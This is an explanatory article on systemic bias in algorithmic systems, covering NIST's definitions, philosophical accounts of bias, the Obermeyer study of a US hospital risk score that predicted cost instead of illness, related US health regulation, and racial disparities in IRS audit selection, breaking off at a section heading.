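# Systemic bias in AI systems: how institutional procedures produce discriminatory effects without conscious prejudice

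## What systemic bias is and how it can enter an AI system

Systemic bias is the tendency of an institution's procedures and practices to favour some social groups over others, whether or not anyone is prejudiced. In the 1970s, for example, Alabama required prison guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. The rule was the same for every applicant, and nobody had to dislike women to apply it. But it excluded about 41 per cent of American women and less than 1 per cent of men, according to figures before the US Supreme Court in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Alabama argued that size was a sign of strength, and the Court answered that the state could test applicants for strength directly.

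AI systems can perpetuate this kind of bias because most of them rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer. When an institution supplies those cases, they reflect its past practices. A model trained on Alabama's old personnel files to select guards would have almost no examples of short guards, and it could easily rank short applicants low even if nobody had programmed a height limit.

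### The NIST definition

Special Publication 1270, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines systemic bias in a way that fits the Alabama case well. In this publication, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) trace systemic bias to procedures and practices of particular institutions that leave some social groups favoured and others disadvantaged or devalued. This "need not be the result of any conscious prejudice", they write, and may come from a majority following existing rules or norms. Their main examples are institutional racism and sexism. They also include everyday infrastructure that its designers did not make accessible to disabled people. A flight of steps, for example, can exclude wheelchair users even if nobody is prejudiced against them.

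NIST distinguishes systemic bias from two other categories. Statistical and computational bias is systematic rather than random error, and typically arises when the data do not represent the population on which an institution uses the system. Human bias is systematic error in people's thinking, which comes from the mental shortcuts they use to reach judgements or fill in missing information. All three can combine in a single system. Schwartz and colleagues think work on AI bias has focused too heavily on whether datasets are representative and algorithms are fair, and has neglected the people and institutions around the software.

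A better sample can reduce sampling error, but even a perfect sample can contain systemic bias, because the data may accurately describe an unfair state of affairs. Kathy Rondon, who works in data governance, made this point in the public comments on NIST's draft. The draft had borrowed an international standard's definition of bias as deviation from the truth, and Rondon pointed out that the truth may be actively discriminatory.

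Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, raised a sharper objection in the same comments. The draft's glossary had used a social psychology textbook's definition of "societal bias" as "an adaptable byproduct of human cognition". Zajko replied that sociologists study such biases as products of identifiable, hierarchical social systems, and that sexism is not a by-product of cognition. The distinction matters because an institution might hope to remove bias from people's thinking through training, but even the best-trained recruiter in Alabama will keep turning women down if the bias is in a height rule. The final version put more emphasis on the societal setting of AI, which NIST's announcement described as the main change from the draft. The announcement also quoted Schwartz, the principal investigator, on the importance of context.

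### From institutional racism to structural injustice

Zajko's complaint has a long history. Stokely Carmichael, a leader of the US civil rights movement, and the political scientist Charles Hamilton introduced the term "institutional racism" in *Black Power* (1967). They contrasted two cases from Birmingham, Alabama. Most people would condemn the bombing of a Black church as the act of individuals, but nobody could point to a culprit for the deaths of hundreds of Black babies each year from a lack of proper food, shelter and medical care. Carmichael and Hamilton still thought institutional racism depended on anti-Black attitudes that pervaded society. Estlund (2020), in a draft on structural injustice, treats institutional racism as a forerunner of that more general idea.

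The term "institutional racism" gained official standing in Britain through the Macpherson report of 1999, which came out of a public inquiry into how London's police had handled the 1993 murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. The report defined it as an organisation's collective failure to provide an appropriate and professional service to people because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin. This failure could be found in processes as well as in attitudes and behaviour. But the definition still relied on "unwitting prejudice", thoughtlessness and stereotyping, so much of it remained psychological, even though the prejudice no longer had to be conscious.

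The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2003) opened *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* with the case of Sandy, a tenant in a central-city apartment building. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes Sandy as a single mother of two brought to the verge of homelessness by ordinary market forces and changes in property use. The landlords and agents she deals with obey the law and treat her decently. Young holds that Sandy still suffers an injustice, because nobody in an affluent society should have such insecure housing while others benefit from the practices that make it insecure.

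Young's argument raises what Estlund calls the culprit problem. If the situation is a wrong, it seems that somebody ought to have committed it. One could avoid the problem by calling Sandy's position bad but not unjust, but Estlund notes that victims usually care a great deal whether they have suffered a wrong or a misfortune. Young instead changed the account of responsibility. In Young (2005), *Responsibility and Global Justice*, obligations of justice arise from the social processes that connect people, so those who take part in the processes share a duty to change them even when they are not to blame. Over about forty years, the idea had stopped depending first on bigotry and then on unwitting stereotypes, and NIST's definition requires neither.

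### Bias without a biased mind

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly describes bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. On this account, bias doesn't require a belief about anybody, so a rule or a program can be biased even when nobody involved is. For example, a coin is biased if it regularly departs from the even odds of a fair coin, and a referee is biased if the calls regularly favour one team.

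Kelly also distinguishes biased processes from biased outcomes, according to a review of the book in Public Discourse (2023). Sampling a single city is a poor way to represent the United States, but the sample is unbiased if that city happens to mirror the country. An unbiased process can also yield a misleading result. For an institution, checking the procedure and checking the results are therefore separate tasks.

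Kelly's account covers some cases that few people would call bias. Someone who always mispronounces the same word, for example, departs systematically from a norm. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of a referee who regularly mistakes one kind of foul for another, but equally often for both teams. This referee seems incompetent but unbiased. Kelly replies that the account aims to sharpen the concept and need not match every ordinary use of the word. The referee example still helps explain systemic bias because it lacks one element, a side that gains. Kelly's further idea of symmetry, the demand to treat like cases alike, supplies that element.

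Gabbrielle Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* explains how a program can break that demand without containing any prejudiced instruction. Johnson's toy example sorts people into those who are good and bad with computers. The program stores people whose age and skill are already known, finds the five closest in age to a new person, and gives that person the label most of the five have. If most older people in the data are bad with computers, an older newcomer will be labelled "bad". The code only calculates distances and contains no statement about old people, but it behaves as if it contained the stereotype. Johnson calls such biases "truly implicit" and suggests that some human biases work in the same way. In Johnson's example, one colleague helps elderly Jan with a video call because they believe old people are bad with computers. Another sincerely denies the belief but helps Jan anyway, perhaps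 because they compare Jan with people they have met before without noticing it.

Johnson gives three ways the data could have come to look like this, and they closely match NIST's categories. The programmer may have collected the data at a library on the day when teenagers were teaching care-home residents to use social media, which is a statistical bias. A prejudiced labeller may have marked competent older people as incompetent, which is a human bias. Or the sample and the labels may be fine, and older people may be worse with computers on average because of how society has treated them. This last possibility is systemic bias. Johnson thinks it explains many of the real cases, and cleaner data collection does not remove it.

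Johnson and Kelly disagree about whether the word "bias" should imply blame. Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) defines a bias as whatever guides a mind or machine to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above, and without some such assumption it could not settle on one interpretation of a scene. A learning program likewise needs assumptions to draw any conclusion about cases outside its training data. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) replies that many standard examples of bias have little to do with evidence that fits several conclusions. The dispute is partly about vocabulary, but if Johnson's definition is used, nobody can simply take the bias out of a working model, as lawyers have begun to notice. In Judicature's *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (2026), Tara Emory and Maura Grossman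 compare two identical loaded dice. A gambler uses one to cheat, and a class of pupils builds the other, with the teacher's permission, to roll as many sixes as possible. Physically inspecting the dice would not reveal that only the gambler's gives anyone an unfair advantage.

### When a disparity counts as bias

A disparity between groups does not seem to prove bias by itself. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), an early study of the subject, calls a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. A program that refuses credit to people who consistently fail to pay their bills is systematic but, in their view, fair, while one that marks down applicants with ethnic surnames is unfair because it relies on something irrelevant to credit. The Notre Dame reviewer similarly observes that a college may favour better-qualified applicants,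 and a judge may convict only where the evidence is strong, without being biased.

Anyone who alleges bias must therefore give a standard for deciding who is similarly placed. Alabama's height and weight rule treated men and women of the same size identically, but among applicants equally able to do the work, it presumably turned away far more women than men. The measurements were accurate, and the charge of bias depends on the claim that applicants should have been compared by ability rather than size.

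The standard can also cover disadvantages that arose before the decision. *Varieties of Bias* describes an evaluator, Dr. R, who admits students to a mathematics programme on test scores alone and deliberately avoids any information about gender. Dr. R rejects a woman with low scores. Compared with men who had the same scores, she has no grounds for complaint. But suppose that women had less access to test preparation, and that this explains both their lower scores and the pattern of Dr. R's rejections. Johnson argues that the method would then be gender-biased, even though it looks impartial. This standard is hard to apply in practice because there is no record of the score someone would have earned with better preparation. Economists have turned part of the idea into a measure called systemic discrimination. It captures how much of a gap in decisions about equally qualified people comes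 through other traits shaped by discrimination elsewhere.

A system can also discriminate when groups get equal results on average. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of disability, where discrimination under US law often depends on whether an assessment screened out an individual who did badly on it because of an impairment. An employer can equalize the average scores of disabled and other applicants and still reject a capable person who needed a different format.

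Lawyers distinguish direct discrimination from disparate impact. Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in US law, means treating people differently because of group membership itself, when everything else the decision-maker sees is the same. Disparate impact, which corresponds to indirect discrimination in European law, occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a group defined by a protected characteristic. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Alabama's height rule is an example of disparate impact.

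### Six steps from an institution's goal to a decision

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems by origin. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the system; technical bias comes from the limits of the tools; and emergent bias appears only in use, often because the users or their circumstances have changed. Twenty years later, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examined how programs that search data for patterns come to discriminate, and found that the discrimination is almost always unintended. This makes its source hard to find and harder to explain to a court. Suppose an employer wants a model to sort job applications. The process has six steps: setting a goal, choosing a target variable, assembling records, choosing features, setting a threshold and having staff act on the result.

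Systemic bias can enter an AI system before any data is collected, when an employer decides what the system is for. A system meant to "find the people who would do this job best" will differ from one meant to "cut two thousand applications to fifty by Friday", and the employer might also decide that it needs no model. Schwartz and colleagues stress that it matters who holds the power to make such choices, since a narrow group of managers will tend to see a narrow range of problems. If past disadvantage has kept some people out of management, it has also kept them out of these decisions, and the managers making them may not think to ask whether good applicants are failing to apply.

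Next the employer has to choose a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. Barocas and Selbst use the example of a "good employee". Personnel files don't record this quality directly, so the employer has to pick something measurable, such as sales, speed or length of service. Whatever the employer picks is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something else, as height stood in for strength in Alabama. If women used to leave the firm early because managers passed them over for promotion, a model that predicts length of service will score women lower, and its predictions will match the files. The error comes from treating length of service as a measure of a good employee, and more data on length of service will only reinforce it.

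The records may also preserve earlier decisions. Johnson cites St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where a program screened applicants for admission. Its author had carefully studied how the staff chose applicants and written the program to match. An inquiry in 1988 found that it unfairly rejected women and people with names that did not sound European. The program had apparently copied the staff's choices well, including their bias. Barocas and Selbst observe that when records result from past intentional discrimination, there is often no obvious way to adjust them, because nobody knows what they would have looked like without it.

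Features are the facts about each person that the model may use, such as qualifications, previous jobs or home address. Leaving out race and sex may not prevent discrimination, because other features can be proxies for group membership, and a program that looks for the most reliable predictors will use them. Postcodes, for example, correlate with race wherever neighbourhoods are segregated. In the computer-skills example, Johnson replaces age with trust in Fox News, a US channel whose median viewer was 65, and the program still classifies the older people as bad with computers. Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem and argues that it has no purely algorithmic solution. In a society with a history of discrimination, the best available predictors of an outcome are often also proxies for a disadvantaged group, so removing them may make predictions less accurate, to a degree that depends on the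 case. If the target variable is itself skewed, some of the measured accuracy only reflects that skew.

The model produces a score, and the institution sets a threshold above or below which it acts. The choice of threshold can turn a modest distortion into a large one. Suppose that two groups of applicants have abilities that follow the same bell curve, but supervisors' past ratings understate the work of one group by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), and the model's scores reproduce those ratings exactly. Underrated applicants then need half a standard deviation more ability than fairly rated applicants to pass. With the threshold at average ability, 50 per cent of the fairly rated group and about 31 per cent of the underrated group pass, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. If the employer raises the threshold by two standard deviations, with the same model and ratings, the shares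 fall to about 2.3 and 0.6 per cent, and the ratio rises to nearly 4 to 1.

Finally, bias can enter when someone acts on the score or lets the software act on it. A recruiter may treat a low score as a reason to look again at an application or as permission to skip it, and may make exceptions more readily for some applicants than for others. Institutions often rely on staff to catch a model's errors. Schwartz and colleagues doubt this safeguard because the teams that build and deploy these systems often misjudge what human oversight can achieve, and because knowing about one's own biases is not enough to control them. Use can also create a bias that was absent at the start. Friedman and Nissenbaum described the program that matched US medical graduates to hospital posts, which served couples badly. This affected few people when most graduates were men, but many more as women entered the profession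 and couples began to look for posts together.

The employer's decisions then become its next set of records. These show how well the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have done. If the model wrongly turned down a capable group, the new records contain little that could correct the error when the next version of the model is trained on them. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions determine the data it learns from next.

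## A US hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

A badly chosen target variable can make a system discriminate even when its predictions are accurate. US hospitals, for example, used a commercial score to decide which patients should get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients had to be considerably sicker than White patients to receive the same score. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care without using race, but the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones.

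The extra help came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, additional primary care appointments and better coordinated treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe how much a patient would benefit, because that would require comparing the same patient's future with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they buy software to predict those needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

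The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received information from their records and decided whether the programme would help them.

### One score, two tests

Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm closely, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this one's inputs, target variable and scores, along with the patients' later costs and health records. They studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as White, all in primary care at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. About seven in ten had commercial insurance, and the rest had Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people. The software used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and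 past costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The researchers tested whether the score was calibrated, meaning that patients with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. This can be written as E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White], where R is the score, Y is the outcome and E is the average. Fairness criteria generally cannot all be met at once, but calibration suited the way the hospital used the score. The result depended on which outcome the researchers used for Y.

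Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. These gaps are about 3 and 4 per cent, so an auditor who checked the software only against cost, the variable it was built to predict, would have found very little wrong.

The score failed as a measure of illness, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their long-term blood sugar reading was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier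 medical studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that a gap of that size implies a 30 per cent difference in mortality from all causes.

These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses is itself a proxy for illness. Patients who seldom see a doctor may have unrecorded conditions, and if this is more common among Black patients, the count understates the gap. Blood tests are less prone to this problem, although they also require a visit.

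To see how many people the gap affected, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Among patients above the 97th percentile, whom the software identified automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That figure is a benchmark, not a forecast for any replacement product, because the simulation used each patient's recorded health, which a model has to predict. The models that the researchers trained fell far short of it.

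### Why equal costs can hide unequal illness

Black patients in the sample cost about 12 per cent more than White patients on average, but they had 58 per cent more active chronic conditions. Compared with White patients who had the same number of conditions, they cost $1,801 less a year. When the particular conditions were also held constant, the difference was $1,144.

Suppose that each condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year among White patients and $1,500 among Black patients, and that a programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $9,000. White patients then need an average of 4.5 conditions to qualify, and Black patients need 6. A White patient with five conditions is accepted with a predicted cost of $10,000, while a Black patient with five conditions is not, because the predicted cost is $7,500. The score may still predict cost perfectly, with everyone scored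 at $9,000 going on to cost exactly $9,000. It would then be calibrated for cost, but it could be calibrated for illness as well only if a condition led to the same spending in both groups.

More data would not remove this bias, just as it would not for the employer who predicts length of service. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

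Spending on a sick person can be low even when they have insurance, because they may live far from a clinic, lack transport, be unable to leave a job or children, or not know that a symptom needs attention. Poverty makes all of these more likely, and in the United States it correlates with race. Race can also affect care more directly. The researchers cite an experiment in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. They also cite evidence that doctors perceive Black patients differently, for instance in their tolerance for pain, and that Black patients trust the health system less. Some studies trace this distrust partly to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

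The study does not divide the $1,801 among these causes, but the kinds of spending make it hard to argue that Black patients simply needed less care. They had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which is roughly what one would expect if treatment came late. Some of the doctors who treated these patients may have been prejudiced, but the developers did not have to be prejudiced for their software to give Black patients lower priority based on the resulting bills. Because past costs were among the inputs, a patient who received little care in one year could also score lower for the next.

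### Is cost a legitimate goal?

The manufacturer had reasons to predict cost. Insurers hold good records of spending, whereas health has many dimensions and no single accepted measure. Predicting cost was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar tools. The patients in the study were also in risk-based contracts, under which a health system typically gains or loses money depending on what its patients' care costs. Such a health system is entitled to care about cost, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was at least part of the programme's purpose.

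Still, the software's stated goal was to predict complex health needs so that a programme could manage them. The financial argument is also weaker than it looks, because the programme may be unable to reduce an expensive patient's costs. According to the researchers, care management mainly prevents the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. (The same article also describes these programmes as widely considered effective at reducing costs, so the evidence on savings may be less settled than this suggests.) An insurer that wants savings should therefore look for avoidable costs, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

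The researchers compared these goals by training three new models on the hospital's own data. All three used the same method and excluded race, and they differed only in whether they predicted total cost, avoidable cost, or the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The researchers tested each model on patients it had not seen in training. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

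| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The total-cost model was best at finding people who would be expensive, which would suit an insurer drawing up next year's budget. For an insurer trying to prevent hospital stays, the avoidable-cost model did better, and it selected about 50 per cent more Black patients than the total-cost model. The illness model captured almost the same share of avoidable costs as the total-cost model (18.2 against 18.7 per cent), and the share of Black patients among those it selected was nearly twice as high. The defence of cost as a goal therefore holds, but it does not justify using total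 cost to choose patients for this programme.

Illness is also an imperfect target. All three models rest on the assumption that the people with the highest scores will benefit most, but some patients may be too sick for an extra appointment to help. Finding out who benefits would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

### Attempts to correct the score

Doctors decided whether to enrol many of the patients the software referred, so they could have corrected its errors, but they made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. If the programme had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at the rates actually observed, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9 per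 cent. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended, so the doctors' judgement only partly explains the result. But the result fits the doubts of Schwartz and colleagues about human oversight. A doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot easily notice that a whole group is scoring too low.

Changing the target variable worked much better. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, so the fault was not limited to one hospital. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of cost and health. The excess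 fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. Some improvement was to be expected because the new target included health, which the test measured, but the size of the reduction is still striking given that cost remained part of the index.

The 84 per cent figure comes from an experiment. In 2019 the researchers hoped to include the improvements in a future version of the product and hoped other manufacturers would follow, though the study did not require this. It is unclear how many care-management scores on the market still predict cost.

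A developer who has only cost data may be able to reduce the problem by giving the model less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) tested this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, using a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential records. They trained two models to predict cost. One used all 150 available variables, including past spending, age, sex and race, while the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and it also selected more Black patients.

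Extra information usually improves a prediction, but it can make a model trained to predict cost worse at predicting illness. Suppose two patients have identical diagnoses, but one spent more last year because she lives near a specialist clinic. Her past spending is a good sign that she will spend more next year, but it gives little reason to expect her to be sicker. A model that predicts cost will still move her up the list. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this for models in which the extra feature has a linear effect. If, among people who are alike in the model's other inputs, a feature is associated with higher cost but with less illness, or has no association with illness, then dropping it makes a cost-trained model better at predicting illness but worse at predicting cost.

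The developer has to know how the feature relates to illness, but developers often use a proxy because they lack good data on the real goal. The experiment supports the explanation of the fault and offers a partial remedy, but it used data modelled on the same hospital's patients, so it does not show whether other companies' scores have the same problem.

### US rules in 2025 and 2026

In 2020 Congress asked a federal health research agency to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. One formula that attracted concern estimated kidney function. It included an adjustment implying that Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar White people, which could restrict Black patients' access to transplants. Anyone who reads that formula can see the adjustment. The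 cost score is harder to regulate because it contains no explicit adjustment for race.

The most relevant rule is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explicitly applied it to "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* that the term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, including a paper flowchart for triage. A score that prompts a doctor to consider a patient for extra care seems to qualify. The organisations that use the tools must comply, and Fierce Healthcare reported that the wider rule also binds health insurers.

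Since 1 May 2025 these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify any such tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The cost score used age and sex, so a search should find it, but a hospital might then check it only for age and sex bias and overlook race. It is also uncertain how actively HHS will enforce the rule. Shortly before the deadline, the American College of Radiology noted that the department had removed several online compliance resources and was going through a major reorganisation.

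The provision on decision tools is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule because they expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, which do not include the decision-tool provision, and confirms that the rest of the rule stands.

In July 2026 HHS (2026) announced the end of disparate-impact liability, which covers unintentional discrimination, under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The change took effect at once and without the usual public consultation, according to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people. The Justice Department had made a similar change to its own regulations in December 2025, arguing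 in the Federal Register (2025) that going beyond intentional discrimination raised serious statutory and constitutional concerns.

A score that ignores race and still disadvantages Black patients is almost purely a case of disparate impact, so the department's Title VI regulations now offer little protection against it. Section 1557 may offer more. An article from the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, argues that it also follows the disparate-impact model. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so the department could try to read it just as narrowly.

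Separate rules required software companies, from January 2025, to give users of federally certified electronic record systems 31 facts about any predictive tool the systems offered, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included the tool's intended use, training data, validation, performance and known risks, which developers also had to manage. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* says the aim was to let clinical users judge an algorithm's fairness and validity. Certified systems support care at more than 96 per cent of US hospitals. The requirement might still not have exposed the fault in the cost score, because a company could have truthfully reported that its score was accurate and equally well calibrated for Black and White patients. To find it, the hospital would have had to ask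 what outcome the company had tested the score against.

In October 2026 the HHS office responsible for health software withdrew these disclosure and risk-management requirements. Its original proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule removes 14 but still abolishes the disclosures, often called "model cards". The law firm Reed Smith notes that the office justified the proposal partly on the grounds that clinical usefulness had not been demonstrated. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and give hospitals more choice. Most of it takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027. After that, hospitals will have to find out from the company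 that sells a score whether it predicts illness or spending.

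## US tax audits chosen without knowledge of race

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race or use it to decide whom to audit. Yet Elzayn, Smith and colleagues found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2025) that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap came from the agency's goal, which was mainly to find wrongly claimed benefits instead of unpaid tax of every kind. The hospital score, by contrast, had a reasonable goal, but its developer chose a poor measure of it.

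### How the IRS selects returns

In an audit, the IRS checks whether a tax return is accurate. Americans filed about 148 million individual returns for 2014, the study's main year, and the IRS selected 0.53 per cent of them for ordinary audits. It conducts roughly 70 per cent of its audits by letter. In these, it asks for documents to support a particular claim and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. In other audits, an examiner meets the taxpayer.

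Many of these letters go to people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and moderate incomes. The credit is refundable, so someone who owes $500 in tax and qualifies for a $2,000 credit receives $1,500. For 2014 the maximum ranged from $496 for a worker without children to $6,143 for one with three or more, and about 19 per cent of taxpayers claimed it. To claim a child, a taxpayer must be a parent or another specified relative and live with the child for more than half the year. The rules are complicated, and official estimates suggest that about a quarter of the money is paid improperly, a figure that includes honest mistakes.

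A program called the Dependent Database chose about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014. It applies rules and risk scores to the tax return and outside records, such as birth records and custody decisions, and no examiner reviews its choices. The details are confidential, but the government has disclosed that audit selection does not consider race or where the taxpayer lives, so the program does not use the postcode, the most familiar proxy for race.

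Audits by letter are cheap for the IRS because they cover few issues and need little staff time. Elzayn and colleagues used logged staff hours and pay to calculate that auditing an EITC return cost the IRS an average of $23.09, or $369.70 if the return included substantial business income. Audits by letter can be much harder on taxpayers. About two-thirds of audits of EITC claimants begin before the IRS has paid the refund, and it typically withholds the money until the audit ends.

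### Estimating race from names and neighbourhoods

To compare audit rates by race, the researchers first had to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black. They used a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, which starts from the Black share of the population and adjusts it for a person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. In terms of odds, the calculation is:

odds of being Black = population odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

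Each ratio compares how common the name or neighbourhood is among Black people with how common it is among everyone else. Suppose that 12 per cent of the population is Black, which gives odds of 0.12 to 0.88, or about 0.136. If a taxpayer's first name is four times as common among Black people, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood three times as common, the odds rise to 0.136 × 4 × 2 × 3, or about 3.3, which is a 77 per cent probability that the taxpayer is Black.

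The multiplication assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably not strictly true, if only because relatives often live near each other. To check the estimates, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. The estimated probabilities were reasonably accurate, though somewhat low for EITC claimants. The main results changed little when they estimated race from neighbourhood alone, which avoids the assumption.

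They then had to turn these probabilities into audit rates. Let b be a taxpayer's estimated probability of being Black, and let Y be 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it did not. The researchers calculated the gap in two ways:

- The probabilistic estimator is Σ bY / Σ b − Σ (1 − b)Y / Σ (1 − b). It divides each person between the groups, so someone with b = 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one.
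- The linear estimator is the slope β in the equation Y = α + βb. It fits a straight line to the audit rates and uses the line to compare b = 0 with b = 1.

The probabilistic estimator underestimates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black (b), because it counts part of each Black person's audit toward the non-Black group. The linear estimator overestimates the gap if people with a higher b face more audits than others of their own race. This could happen if distinctively Black names are associated with poverty, and poverty with audits. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

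In an invented example, 1,000 taxpayers have b = 0.8 and another 1,000 have b = 0.2, and these probabilities are correct. In the high-b group, the IRS audits 3 per cent of Black taxpayers and 2 per cent of the others. In the low-b group, it audits 2 per cent and 1 per cent. Overall, it audits 28 of the 1,000 Black taxpayers and 12 of the 1,000 others, a true gap of 1.6 percentage points. A researcher who cannot observe race knows only that the high-b group had 28 audits and the low-b group 12. The probabilistic estimator gives audit rates of 2.48 per cent for Black taxpayers and 1.52 per cent for the others, a gap of 0.96 points. The linear estimator divides the 1.6-point difference between the two groups' audit rates by the 0.6 difference in b, which gives a gap of about 2.67 points.

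In the North Carolina records, both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. The national estimates of the gap in audit rates were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. The lower estimate implies that the IRS audited 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of others. The researchers found similar gaps in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

### Where the gap arose

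Black taxpayers are more likely than others to claim the EITC, and the IRS audited claimants more than four times as often as non-claimants. But this explains only 20 to 21 per cent of the racial gap in audit rates in the researchers' main breakdown. Between 70 and 73 per cent arose because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants, and the remaining 7 to 8 per cent came from the same disparity among non-claimants. Other reasonable breakdowns put the share from differences among claimants between 32 and 83 per cent.

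By the probabilistic estimate, the IRS audited 3.00 per cent of Black EITC claimants and 1.04 per cent of other claimants. Almost all of the difference came from audits by letter. Among unmarried men who claimed dependants, the difference exceeded four percentage points.

Direct discrimination is unlikely to explain the racial disparity in audits among claimants, because selection is largely automated and race is not an input. Elzayn and colleagues could not rule it out for higher-income taxpayers, whose returns a person may help select.

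Black claimants tended to underreport larger amounts of tax, except at the very top of the range, but this does not fully explain why the IRS audited them more often. Among people who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often at every level. The researchers measured underreporting with 71,878 research audits, for which the IRS picks returns at random and examines them almost line by line. They could not use ordinary audits for this because those reveal errors only in returns that the IRS decided to check.

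### How the goal changes the ranking

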